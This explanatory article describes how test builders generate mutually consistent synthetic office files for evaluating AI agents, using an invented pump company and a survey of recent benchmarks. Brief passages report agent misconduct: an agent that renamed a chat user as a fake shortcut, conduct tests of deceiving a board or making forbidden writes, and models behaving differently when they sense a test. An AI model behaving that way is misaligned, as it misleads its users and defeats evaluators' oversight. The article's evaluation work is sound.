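# Generating interlinked synthetic documents with language models for agent evaluation

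## Why agent tests need invented files that agree with one another

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work in steps. It opens files, runs code or sends messages, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. To test how well agents do office work, developers and researchers give them typical office material (spreadsheets, memos, slide decks, emails, support tickets) and a task that uses it. Real organisations rarely release such material, so test builders increasingly generate it, using language models for some or all of the writing. A file set is all the generated files and records that describe one invented person, company or project.

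A single convincing memo is easy to generate, but a set of files is harder because the files refer to the same people and money, and a test built on them only works if they agree.

### What an agent test consists of

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines useful terms for agent testing. A task is one test, which specifies what the agent receives and what counts as success. A trial is one run of the agent on a task, and testers run several trials because a model's output varies between runs. A grader is the logic that scores the result. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including tool calls and reasoning, while the outcome is the final state of the agent's environment. The transcript and outcome can differ. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

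An office test gives the agent a set of files, tools to read and perhaps change them, and an instruction. The grader checks the agent's work against an answer key, which is either the stored correct answer or a program that computes it. When the agent must write a report rather than give a number, testers use a rubric (a list of separately scored criteria) and often have a language model, called an LLM judge, do the scoring.

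*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm. Each of its 175 tasks has an instruction in English, a list of checkpoints worth points, a program that verifies each checkpoint, and code that sets up the environment. The agent gets a browser, a code editor and a terminal, plus internal websites for code, shared documents, project tracking and chat. Language models play the agent's colleagues. In one finance task, the agent has to contact the right finance director to settle ambiguous questions.

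Office tasks of this sort seldom involve only one file. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone may introduce a project decision in an email, revise it in a later discussion, justify it in a planning document and finally record it in a ticket. Nothing in the data links these records, so anyone who wants to know why the decision was made has to work out how they connect. In *Finch* (2025), a test of finance and accounting work drawn mainly from real company files, 86.6% of the 172 workflows involve more than one file, counting both inputs and reference answers, and the largest involves 14. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) adds that a single user's work depends heavily on their own folders and what they have saved there.

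### A small example: Harrow Pumps

Harrow Pumps, an invented firm, has just closed the third quarter of 2026. Three files describe the quarter: a sales workbook, a memo dated Friday 9 October 2026, and a slide deck for the board.

| Fact | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps sold | 1,240 | chosen by the test builder |
| Price per pump | $85 | chosen by the test builder |
| Discount | 4% | chosen by the test builder |
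| Gross sales | $105,400 | 1,240 × $85 |
| Value of the discount | $4,216 | 4% of $105,400 |
| Net sales | $101,184 | $105,400 − $4,216 |
| Net sales, second quarter | $93,600 | chosen by the test builder |
| Growth in net sales | 8.1% | $7,584 ÷ $93,600 |

A figure, date or name that appears in more than one file is a shared fact. A value computed from other facts is a derived fact. Many facts, like the net sales figure here, are both. The weekday in the memo's date is also a derived fact, since the date 9 October 2026 determines that it is a Friday.

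Even in this small example, changing the discount to 5% changes net sales to $100,130 and growth to 7.0%, so the builder has to correct every file that carries either number. A plausible task would be to check the growth figure on the board slide before the meeting. The agent has to open the deck, find both quarters in the workbook, and notice that growth is calculated from net sales. If it compares third-quarter gross sales with second-quarter net sales, it will get 12.6%.

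### Why real files are seldom usable

Confidentiality makes it hard to test agents on a real company's files. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) points out that a team building software on top of a client's sales, billing and support systems cannot test it on the client's live records. *SynthCorp* (2026) describes this lack of access as a primary bottleneck in developing data agents. Publishing real files is even harder. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a synthetic collection of about 512,000 company documents, rests on the judgement that nobody could release a real collection of that size and variety without breaching confidentiality. Even if a company agrees to a private test, someone has to write the questions and answers, and *CoverSynth* (2026) notes that confidentiality also limits the use of outside annotators for this work.

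The main exception is Enron, the American energy trader that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. According to *A survey of statistical network models* (2009), the courts subpoenaed the email of most of its employees, and the US energy regulator then put the database online. Researchers have used it ever since. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) reports 619,446 messages from 158 managers and executives, none of whom gave informed consent. The collection also has no answer key, because it comes without questions or relevance judgements.

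Critics also call the Enron email collection old and narrow. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge*, describes Enron as a "singular, pathological organizational context", which is fair because its top executives were guilty of accounting fraud. The newer Avocado collection holds about two million items from 279 accounts at a defunct technology firm. It has emails and attachments, but no matching support tickets, customer records or financial records.

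*EmailBench* (2026) still uses the Enron archive as a model for its invented messages, calendar entries and tasks, and it keeps publicly documented names, addresses and roles. According to its provenance notes, public availability alone does not establish permission to reuse every item. So invented text still raises privacy questions if it includes real people.

*Finch* went further and used the Enron spreadsheets, about 15,000 files alongside 500,000 emails. Its builders wanted email threads with both the starting file and the finished one attached, so that the test would consist of real work from end to end, but such threads were relatively rare. In other cases experts had to adapt existing attachments or create the missing files, so even a test that starts from real files can contain a good deal of reconstruction. The whole effort took more than 700 expert hours, or about four hours per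 workflow.

### What public archives and hand-built companies cost

Public archives avoid the confidentiality problem, but models have already read them. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins. Its builders found that some models could give the average forward interest rates implied by Treasury yields in December 1995 without opening a document. They removed every question that the leading models of the time could answer from memory, which left 246. They then set aside the ones that both of their strongest agents got right.

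The filter soon became outdated, because by the time the paper appeared, newer models could already answer some of the surviving questions from memory. The builders have also posted the questions and answers online, though none of the models they tested with web search referred to them. By contrast, no model can have learned the third-quarter sales of an invented company like Harrow before someone publishes them. If the files leak, a builder with a good generator can produce another company from a new seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices.

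A Treasury archive is also only one kind of office material. Its revised statistics, changing units and awkward tables are useful for testing, but it has no colleagues for an agent to ask and no customer records that an agent could damage.

Building a company by hand solves most of this but takes a lot of work. Xu and colleagues report that TheAgentCompany took 20 people more than two months and about 3,000 person-hours, or roughly 17 hours per task. They drew much of the content from their own experience of such workplaces and concede that it may not match what real firms do. Expert-written questions can take even longer. *CoverSynth* cites 12,000 hours of annotation for a single document-search test, ViDoRe V3.

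Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, add that hand-built environments tend to cover only a few business systems and are expensive to extend. They have an interest in saying so because they offer a competing product, but their figures support the claim about expense. Their generator produces a company of 20,000 employees and roughly 250,000 records in about nine minutes. That time excludes the work of writing the generator, but a builder does that work once and can then generate as many companies as the tests need.

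### Consistency and realism are different demands

Invented files are useful only if they are consistent and realistic, which are two separate properties. Consistency is how well the files agree with one another and with the fact record, the hidden structured store of what is true in the invented world. Realism is how closely a file set resembles what a real organisation would hold, in content, statistics and form.

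Harrow's files can agree with one another and still not look like those of a real business. Suppose the workbook, memo and deck all show net sales of $101,184 and growth of 8.1%, and the orders in the workbook add up correctly. Those orders could still be 124 purchases of exactly ten pumps each, from customers called Acme 1 to Acme 124, with each order timestamped exactly seventeen hours after the one before.

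Now suppose the orders vary in size and bunch towards the end of the quarter, the customers have believable names, and the memo sounds like a tired sales manager complaining about a late shipment. The memo also gives net sales as $105,400, because the generator did not subtract the discount. A reader who saw only the memo would not notice the error.

Builders run into both failures. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* lists patterns that language models repeat when a value should look arbitrary, such as company names that are variants of "ACME" and timestamps like 123456789. Flynt warns of the opposite problem, that a model writing files directly will invent details that conflict across documents.

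Consistency does not guarantee realism, as Gruenbaum and colleagues show most clearly. Their generator derives the records of every business system from one shared store, so a customer has the same identity in the sales system, the support desk and the call recordings. Yet their detector, which looks for signs of synthetic generation such as numbered variants of a name, at first flagged 55.2% of records. They reduced this to zero through separate work on realism. Sutradhar and colleagues openly separate the two. They focus on causal structure and consistency, and do not explicitly model statistical realism (message lengths, response times) or what they call pragmatic realism, such as the way a "sounds good" sent to everyone closes a discussion.

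The two demands conflict somewhat, since real companies' files contradict each other. People work from old versions, mistype names and enter the same customer twice. Sutradhar and colleagues require the files to record and explain reversals, so that a changed decision counts as part of the story. Gruenbaum and colleagues deliberately put flaws such as duplicates and empty fields into 3% of records.

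A test can include errors as long as the builder knows about them. A planned flaw is an error, stale version or contradiction that the builder put in on purpose and recorded. If Harrow's builder plants 12.6% on the board slide and notes it, the task of checking the slide has a definite answer. But if the 12.6% slipped in unnoticed and the answer key treats the slide as correct, an agent that catches the error is marked wrong.

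### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

How much a defect harms a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of ability measures whether the agent can do the work of finding the figures, applying the discount and arriving at 8.1%. A test of conduct measures how the agent behaves while it works, particularly whether it deceives anyone or does something it isn't permitted to do.

One set of files can serve both purposes. During a task in TheAgentCompany, an agent could not find the person it needed on the chat system, so it gave another user that person's name. Xu and colleagues list this among common agent failures, as a fake shortcut around the hard part of a task. It would be the main finding for a tester interested in conduct. The benchmark by Gruenbaum and colleagues includes a simpler check. The agent may read the company's data but not change it, and it fails the test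 if it attempts a forbidden write.

In a test of ability, an accidental contradiction mainly distorts the score. Suppose the answer key and the workbook give net sales of $101,184, but the memo gives $105,400. An agent that relies on the memo is marked wrong even though it read the memo correctly. Anthropic advises that when a capable model fails all of many trials, the task is most likely broken. That check may well miss a contradiction between files, because the agent will pass the trials where it uses the workbook and fail those where it uses the memo, giving a middling pass rate that looks like ordinary difficulty.

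The same mistake is worse in a test of the agent's conduct, because whether the agent was deceptive depends on what it had reason to believe. Suppose a manager asks the agent to make the quarter look strong, and the agent writes that net sales grew by 12.6%. If all three files support 8.1%, the agent has either made an error or deliberately misled the board, and the transcript may show which. But if the memo contains a stray $105,400 labelled "net", the agent has an innocent explanation. An agent that notices the mismatch and corrects the workbook without asking may also be marked as overstepping, even though the test builder's mistake prompted the edit.

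Obviously fake files can make a test of ability too easy. If the background files are repetitive filler and only the relevant ones have any detail, an agent can pick out the relevant ones by their level of detail. Tidy tables also let it avoid the merged cells, nested headers and scattered calculations that *Finch* found in real workbooks. In a test of conduct, the concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent that thinks Acme 1 to Acme 124 are invented may behave better than it would at a real firm, or more carelessly because nobody stands to lose anything. Either way, the tester doesn't learn what it would do with real customers.

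## How contradictions arise when a model writes the files directly

Suppose Harrow's test builder has only a language model and a one-page brief listing the quarter's facts. The builder could request the workbook, the memo and the deck separately, giving the model the same brief each time. The requests can run at the same time, and a mistake in the memo cannot spread to the deck.

The model has to make up anything the brief leaves out, and it does so separately for each file. If the brief mentions a late shipment without naming the customer, the model may name Fenwick Irrigation in the memo and Northgate Farms in the slide deck. A more capable model doesn't solve this, because neither file contradicts the brief.

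The other simple method is a chain, in which each new file is written with the earlier ones supplied. The builder asks for the workbook, then supplies the brief and the workbook and asks for the memo, then supplies all three and asks for the deck. The model can then copy the customer's name from the memo into the deck. But it has more to read for each new file. In a chain of 100 files of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), it reads almost five million tokens of earlier files in total, including any mistakes in them.

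### Six kinds of error

| Error | Example in Harrow's files |
|---|---|
| Wrong name or identifier | The workbook lists order HP-2071, and the memo calls the same order HP-2017. |
| Wrong figure | The deck shows 1,420 pumps sold, when the brief gives 1,240. |
| Impossible order of dates | An order placed on 12 August ships on 3 August. |
| Reference to a missing file | The memo tells readers to see a returns schedule, which does not exist. |
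| Changed unit or definition | The deck gives "sales" of $105,400 and the memo "sales" of $101,184, because one is gross and the other net. |
| Future leak | An email dated 20 August mentions the final sales for the quarter. |

A changed definition is especially awkward because both numbers are correct and only their label is ambiguous. References to missing files arise partly because real memos mention attachments. A model asked for a realistic memo will mention some too, whether or not the builder planned to create them.

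Sutradhar and colleagues use the term "future leak" for cases where their generator described a phase of a project and referred to something that happened later. This is easy to explain if the model works from a summary of the whole period. Harrow's brief covers July to September, so a model writing the August email is also given September's results.

One mistake can also cause several others. If the model misreads the discount, net sales and growth will be wrong too, even if it does the arithmetic correctly.

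### How small error rates add up

If each mention of a shared fact has probability *p* of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* mentions are right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, *p* is 0.99:

- For 50 mentions, 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605, so the files are free of errors about 60% of the time.
- For 500 mentions, 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.0066, so they are free of errors less than 1% of the time. On average they contain five errors.

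Harrow's three files could easily mention shared names, dates and figures 50 times. A few dozen files would reach 500 mentions. To have a 90% chance of getting all 500 right, the model could average only about one error per 4,700 mentions.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to work out how long a task a model can complete without a mistake. For a success rate *s* and a per-step accuracy *p*, the length is ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*). A model that gets 1% of mentions wrong therefore has an even chance of writing a set of files with 69 mentions and no errors. At a 0.1% error rate, the number rises to 693. Better models help a great deal, since a tenfold cut in the error rate allows about ten times as many mentions.

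Even so, large collections need more accuracy than any model is likely to achieve unaided. EnterpriseRAG-Bench has about half a million documents. If each mentioned ten shared facts, there would be five million mentions, and even with an error rate of one in a million, the chance of having no errors in the collection would be less than 1%.

### Why errors in a chain are not independent

The formula assumes that errors in different mentions are independent. This is only roughly true when the model writes each file separately, because it may misread the same unclear sentence in the brief each time. The assumption fails badly when the model writes the files in a chain, because it copies facts from one file into another.

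Suppose the 50 mentions consist of ten facts, each mentioned five times. Suppose also that the model gets the first mention of each fact right 99% of the time, then copies whatever it wrote. Chaining then raises the chance of an error-free set from about 60%, the figure for independent errors, to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

In the remaining 10% of sets, all five mentions of the fact are wrong in the same way, so comparing the files will not expose the error. If the answer key comes from the brief, an agent that reads the files correctly will be marked wrong.

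*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) provides direct evidence of this copying. A model received a work brief containing twelve facts and wrote it out again for the next model, which saw only that message. After six steps, a strong model had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format Zeng tried. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters had kept between 61% and 82%.

Zeng then replaced one person's name with a false one halfway through the small model's chains. The false name survived to the end in 83–100% of them, depending on the format. True names survived at about the same rate, so the model was copying names without any tendency to correct them, but it could hardly have corrected the false one because nothing else in the message showed that it was wrong. Zeng detected no damage to the other eleven facts, but they did not depend on the name the way Harrow's growth figure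 depends on the discount.

Errors may also make new errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, and edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, but not for the Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. For a builder using a reasoning model, plain copying is probably the larger problem.

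Zeng's strong model lost very little content in a relay where models only had to repeat it, whereas *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeated translation distorted texts, generally more in longer chains. Zeng attributes such losses to steps that transform the content. A model writing a board slide from a memo copies the figures but also selects, shortens and rephrases, so Zeng's result is probably close to the best case for a chain of files.

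### OrgForge's three-way comparison

Flynt compared both simple methods with OrgForge on ten incidents at a software company. OrgForge is a simulator in which program code decides the facts and a language model supplies only the wording. For each incident, the chained and separate methods each produced five files from a brief, while OrgForge produced about 20, including tickets, chat threads, code changes and reviews of what went wrong.

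Flynt used two measures. Entity agreement concerns the people, technical components and ticket numbers that the files mention. Fidelity concerns how well the text matches the underlying facts:

fidelity = 0.35 × entity recall + 0.45 × entailment + 0.20 × numeric agreement

Entity recall is the share of the names and identifiers in the facts that also appear in the text. For entailment, a small language model checks whether the text supports statements built from the facts, such as one giving the cause of the incident. For numeric agreement, a number passes if it is within 15% of the right value.

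| | OrgForge | Chained | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity agreement | 0.992 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| Fidelity | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.532 |
| Files per incident | 19.5 on average | 5 | 5 |

Chaining raised entity agreement by 0.20 but fidelity by only 0.008, a gain far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Flynt calls this pattern "consistent hallucination". If the first file contains an invented cause for an outage, the later files repeat it, so the files agree with each other but are wrong about the cause.

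OrgForge's lead is harder to interpret because Flynt did not measure the three methods in the same way. For OrgForge, entity agreement is the share of mentioned names that match the simulator's records. For the other two methods, it is the overlap between pairs of files, meaning the number of names they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose Harrow's memo correctly names two managers and an order, while the deck correctly names one of the managers and the order. Both files would score 1.0 against the records, but the pair would score 0.67 on overlap, although neither contains an error.

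Flynt argues that the unequal number of files put OrgForge at a disadvantage, since 20 varied files form many more pairs and naturally mention different people. That would be true if OrgForge's score came from comparing pairs of files, as one passage of the paper suggests. But the notes to the results describe comparing files with the records, which does not penalize a file for omitting a name that another file includes.

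The fidelity scores have a similar problem. Flynt checked OrgForge's files against the simulator's record of the incident, and the other methods' files against the brief. Entity recall, one of the score's three components, also penalises omissions. A chat message that mentions one of four people in the brief scores 0.25 for recall even if everything in it is true. Flynt reports the three components only for OrgForge, so readers can't tell how far the other methods contradicted the brief and how far they left things out. Zeng's strong model kept nearly all of its twelve facts, so a fidelity of 0.54 would be surprisingly low if it mainly reflected false statements.

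The 15% tolerance is also too loose for financial files. Harrow's net sales are $101,184, so the check would accept anything from about $86,000 to $116,000, including the gross figure of $105,400. It would also accept growth of 7.0% in place of 8.1%.

Finally, the experiment is small, and one person built OrgForge, set up the two methods it was compared with, and measured all three. The results support the view that a model given the facts explicitly will usually reproduce them, but they are weak evidence for the size of OrgForge's advantage.

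The comparison between chained and separate files is more trustworthy because Flynt used the same brief, number of files and measures for both. It suggests that showing a model the earlier files makes names more consistent without making the content more accurate. Flynt infers from these averages that invented facts spread, so Zeng's planted name is still more direct evidence of this.

### Contradictions within long texts

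Models also contradict themselves within a single document. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. An LLM judge looked for contradictions and quoted the conflicting passages. The paper's 19 error types include confused names, mismatched quantities and impossible times, much like the errors in Harrow's files. Errors in factual details and timelines were the most common.

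GPT-5 with reasoning made 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.52, and the weakest model made 3.66. Most models made more errors when given only a minimal plot than when given an opening, an outline or a fixed ending. This fits the problem with thin briefs, which make the model invent more details and then keep track of them.

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, as it would at a constant error rate. At the same rates, 500,000 words of office files would contain about 26 contradictions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about six from GPT-5. These estimates are rough, because a financial memo has more figures to get wrong than a story does, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Li and colleagues also found that certain types of error tend to occur together, which is another reason to doubt that errors are independent.

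Longer texts do not always have more errors per word. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models had a lower error density at 12,000 words than at 3,000. But a judge may undercount errors in much longer texts. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), the number of contradictions that a judge reports in stories of 50,000 or 100,000 words grows far more slowly than the text, because the judge cannot list them all. If a model reads a large file set and reports only a few contradictions, the builder should expect that it missed some.

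### Corruption over repeated edits

Builders usually revise the files after the model first writes them. When a fact such as Harrow's discount changes, they may well ask a model to update the files that depend on it.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much repeated editing by models damages documents. Its test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, programming and music notation. A model makes an edit and is then told to reverse it. In one case, it splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a reference answer for each edit.

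They ran 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits in all. The similarity to the original, in per cent, fell as follows for the three strongest:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

By the end, the three leading models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. The trade publication IT Brew misreported the 25% as how often the leading models corrupted data ("about one-quarter of the time").

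Most edits did little harm. About 80% of the damage came from occasional failures, each a loss of at least ten percentage points. Over 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such failure. A builder who spot-checks a few edited files could therefore easily see only good ones. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

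Giving four of the models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their scores by about six points on average. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, cautions that this set-up was simplified and that the whole benchmark is a stress test. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 14.7% after 20 edits, and about 16 months later GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%.

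One correction to Harrow's files is closer to the two-edit column than the twenty-edit one. But builders who revise a company many times will get worse results, particularly if its documents are long. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Regenerating Harrow's memo from a corrected brief may be safer than continuing to patch it, but the model will then have to invent the missing details again and may name a different customer as the cause of the late shipment.

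## Planning the files first and writing them in order of dependence

Harrow's memo and deck could name different customers as the cause of the late shipment because nobody had chosen the customer before the model began writing. A builder can instead plan the whole set first, deciding which files exist, the date of each, and which earlier files it uses. The model then writes each file after its sources, so that it can read them. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, from Microsoft, applies this method to a single office worker's computer.

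### From a persona to a planned computer

The process begins with a persona, a short description of an invented person. The paper's running example is a financial advisor who uses return forecasts from the investment firm Vanguard to balance portfolios between shares and bonds. That is too little detail to determine what would be on the advisor's computer, so a language model expands it into a user profile. The advisor becomes Margaret Forsythe of Meridian Wealth Partners in Denver, who has a manager, a junior associate, a compliance officer to satisfy and five current projects. The profile also covers her habits, such as drafting analysis in Excel before summarising it in Word and accumulating versions of the same spreadsheet.

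The model next writes a filesystem policy, which sets out how this user stores files. The policy gives the start date of the computer's history (5 November 2022), the drives and default folders, and a naming style with examples such as "AllocationModel_v2.xlsx". Before any of the files has content, the model draws up an inventory that lists each file's location, type, date, description and origin, such as a web download.

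The plan also includes a dependency graph, a map of which files draw on which others. A link can mean that one file cites another, derives from it, replaces it as a later version or, if the other file is an archive, was extracted from it.

### Writing in topological order

A topological order is any order in which every file comes after the files it draws on. The pipeline finds one with a method that Arthur Kahn published in 1962. The model first writes the files that draw on nothing, then keeps writing files whose sources all exist until none are left. If several files are ready at once, the one with the earliest date goes first.

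Part of Forsythe's file list shows how this works:

| File | Date | Listed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard return projections (PDF) | 10 January 2025 | none (web download) |
| Workbook of projections by asset class | 15 January 2025 | the Vanguard PDF |
| Conservative allocation model, version 1 | 14 February 2025 | none |
| Conservative allocation model, version 2 | 22 July 2025 | version 1 |
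| Analysis of seven share and bond splits | 15 September 2025 | the workbook and a file of interest-rate data |

The pipeline first tries to download the real PDF. The model then writes the workbook with the PDF in context, copying Vanguard's ten-year forecasts into a table. Later, it writes the September analysis with the workbook in context, so it can use the same forecasts.

According to the paper, the allocation models also build on the workbook, but the printed list shows no source for version 1. The link may only have been left out of the printed sample. Topological ordering only accounts for links in the plan, so if this one is missing from the graph itself, the model would write version 1's expected returns without the workbook as input, and version 2 would inherit them.

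For Harrow, the order would be workbook, memo, deck, the same as in a chain. In larger sets, the model reads less than it would in a chain, because it reads only the files that the new one draws on. If each file in the earlier 100-file chain drew on only two others, the model would read about 200,000 tokens of earlier files instead of almost five million.

However, the model writes unlinked files without comparing them. Suppose Harrow's set also includes a support ticket about the late shipment. The ticket and the memo can still disagree unless the plan links them or names the customer in both descriptions.

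A topological order also requires a graph without loops. If Harrow's memo quotes the deck and the deck quotes the memo, neither can be written first. Real offices solve this with drafts, and a planner can do the same by listing a draft memo, then the deck, then a final memo.

The Microsoft team built 1,000 computers this way with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The computers started with an average of 111.6 files (median 89, range 72 to 595). An agent then played each computer's owner for about a month of simulated work, which raised the average to 197.4. The paper reports the number, type and size of the files, but not how often the starting files contradict one another.

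### WINSYN plans the events

Sutradhar and colleagues plan what happens in a project and leave the individual messages until last. Their pipeline, WINSYN, generates the emails of a team of 22 to 25 people over 100 to 117 days. They considered letting simulated employees interact freely, but expected them to go off on tangents. It would also have been hard to establish the right answer to any question about the result. So WINSYN starts from a seed document, a short account of the project's main events such as a newsletter or a list of software changes, and expands it in stages:

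1. **Company.** The model invents the employees, with their roles, backgrounds and managers.
2. **Epics.** It divides the project into 5 to 10 large pieces of work, which software teams call epics. Each has dates, staff and links to the epics it depends on.
3. **Tasks.** It divides each epic into 5 to 10 tasks, again with dates, staff and links.
4. **Daily diaries.** For every task and every working day on it, the model records what each person did, what held them up, who solved the problem and who talked to whom.
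5. **Questions and answers.** It writes these from the diaries.
6. **Emails.** It writes these from the diaries too, with the answers already fixed.

The model writes the epics in three separate steps, starting with an opening epic for planning, then the middle epics, and finally a closing one. The steps are separate because a single request for all the epics merged the whole project into one phase.

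The diaries are WINSYN's fact record. One of WINSYN's four datasets follows the development of new features for the code editor VS Code. On 22 August 2025, an engineer, Elena Morozova, finds that an earlier decision left a layout option ambiguous, and a colleague, Maya Chen, settles it. Two emails from that morning then cover the same exchange in more detail.

The pipeline writes the answers before the emails. If the model had to work out the answers from more than a hundred finished emails, it would face the same task as the agents under test, and its answers might be no more reliable than theirs. Once the answers are fixed, the emails may add detail but must not change them. Afterwards, the pipeline traces each sentence of an answer to the diaries, and from there to the emails that support it. It also adds distractors, such as office notices and threads in which someone makes a mistake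 and then corrects it.

The plan also keeps each request to the model small. To write a diary entry, the model needs only the task, its epic, the handoffs from earlier tasks and the requirements of later ones. WINSYN's calls average only about 1,000 tokens.

But each of the four datasets, which contain 127 to 181 emails, took between 5,284 and 8,188 model calls, or roughly 30 to 65 per email. Sutradhar and colleagues report that the cost grows in proportion to the project's length and roughly with the square of the number of employees, epics and tasks, and they call larger datasets prohibitively expensive.

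### Future leaks and validation loops

WINSYN is prone to leaking future information because the seed document describes the project in retrospect. The pipeline labels passages that fall outside an epic's dates as future references, and a model reviews the labels. The model that plans the tasks still receives these passages, although leaving them out would be safer. Its prompt allows it to use them to understand where the work is heading but forbids it to mention or paraphrase them.

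The locked answers create a similar risk. The pipeline shows the model the answers to questions that employees ask on later dates, so that an email doesn't contradict them. A model writing an email for August may therefore be shown an answer that summarises events in September.

WINSYN's appendix describes a loop for catching errors after each stage. A model criticises the output against a list of requirements, a validator passes or fails it, and a model revises whatever failed. This continues until the output passes or the attempts run out. The critic has its own prompt and, where possible, runs as a separate call, so that the model is less likely to approve its own mistakes. The main checks are:

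| Stage | Requirement | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Epics | Every fact in the seed document belongs to an epic, and no epic adds unsupported claims | text matching by code, plus comparison of meaning |
| Epics | The graph has no loops and the dates are feasible | model review and date arithmetic |
| Tasks | Every input that a task needs is an output of an earlier task | code, with repairs by a model |
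| Answers | The diaries support every claim | model review, with failed answers rewritten or dropped |
| Emails | Dates, roles and content agree with the known facts | model review |

The check on task inputs is the most dependable of these. Each task lists the files it will produce, such as "risk_register.csv", and code confirms that every file a later task needs is on an earlier task's list. This keeps references to missing files out of the plan without relying on a model's judgement. An email can still mention an attachment that no task produced, because the check does not cover the text of emails. An optional scheduling program handles dates in a similar way. It goes through the tasks in topological order and limits how many one person can work on at once.

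It is harder to tell how well the model's reviews work, because Sutradhar and colleagues do not report how many errors the loops caught or how many remained. They say they put so much effort into the loops because even the best models made "subtle and not-so-subtle errors" in following instructions.

Parts of the plan also appear in the emails. In the VS Code example, the subject line begins "Update: T2", where T2 is the task's number in the plan, and the first message refers to decisions from T1. Real teams also put ticket numbers in subject lines, but these numbers reveal some of the order of the work, which the agent is supposed to reconstruct.

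### Building around real documents

A builder can also start with real documents, called anchors, and invent only the material around them. In *WorkGenesis*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this to produce 20,000 training tasks across 65 occupations.

An agent receives a description of an occupation from O*NET, the US government's database of jobs, and searches the web for documents that someone in that job would handle. It opens each candidate and applies seven checks, including whether the file is genuine, has enough content to support real work and has not appeared in an earlier task. The agent detects reuse by comparing web addresses and hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents.

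Another agent then lists what the real files leave out and writes companion files to fill the gaps. If the anchor is a product catalogue, the task may also need a supplier's price list that covers the same products in the same currency. The agent has to reopen every file it writes and confirm that names, totals and dates agree across the package. If a later trial run exposes a contradiction, the pipeline can change the companion files, the request or the rubric, but never the real documents. When a companion file misquotes an anchor, the companion file is therefore the one to correct.

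The anchors do not necessarily matter much to the task. In one example, an engineer has to choose a safety guard for a metal-forming machine, using 12 files. Three are real booklets from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. The other nine are invented and include a floor plan, measurements, cost estimates and tests of how quickly the machine stops. The engineer has to work out how far a hinged guard must stand from the danger point:

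63 × (0.42 + 0.10) + 2.0 = 34.76 inches

Here 0.42 seconds is the longest stopping time in the tests and 0.10 seconds is an allowance for response. Only 14.5 inches are available, so the hinged guard fails. All these numbers come from the invented files, and the request describes the booklets as background. The real documents make the setting more believable, but the builder still has to keep nine invented files consistent.

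*MemoryDocDataSet* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies more on real documents. Its test has 50 small worlds, each with three to five long documents made from US court opinions. About three-quarters of the 1,000 questions require a system to learn from an invented conversation which document matters, then find the answer in that document.

The opinions come from the Caselaw Access Project, a Harvard Law School collection of 6.9 million. For each world, the pipeline picks documents at random, then invents three to five people and a graph of five to ten events spread over at least six months. Finally, it writes five conversations in topological order, each tied to an event. At least 40% of the conversations must refer to a document.

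The court opinions are chosen at random, so they may be unrelated, and the invented events have to connect them. Single opinions were too short for the test, so the pipeline bundles them into documents of 20,000 to 50,000 tokens. A conversation about a whole bundle may seem odd, because lawyers normally discuss a particular case. The appendix is also unclear about how the conversations stay consistent, because it describes each one as able to refer to earlier ones but also as generated independently.

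Using real documents didn't guarantee correct answers either. When Xie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the questions and answers, it accepted roughly 40% under strict instructions and 55% under lenient ones. They kept all 1,000 and published the level of agreement between the two reviews for each world. These acceptance rates are low for an answer key, though the reviewer may well have rejected some good answers and is also the model that generated them.

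### The costs of real anchors

Anchors provide detail that would be hard to invent, such as 40,000 tokens of legal argument or a regulator's full guidance on machine guards. But they are nearly always documents that an organisation chose to publish, so the model still has to write the internal memos, ledgers and email threads that are hard to obtain.

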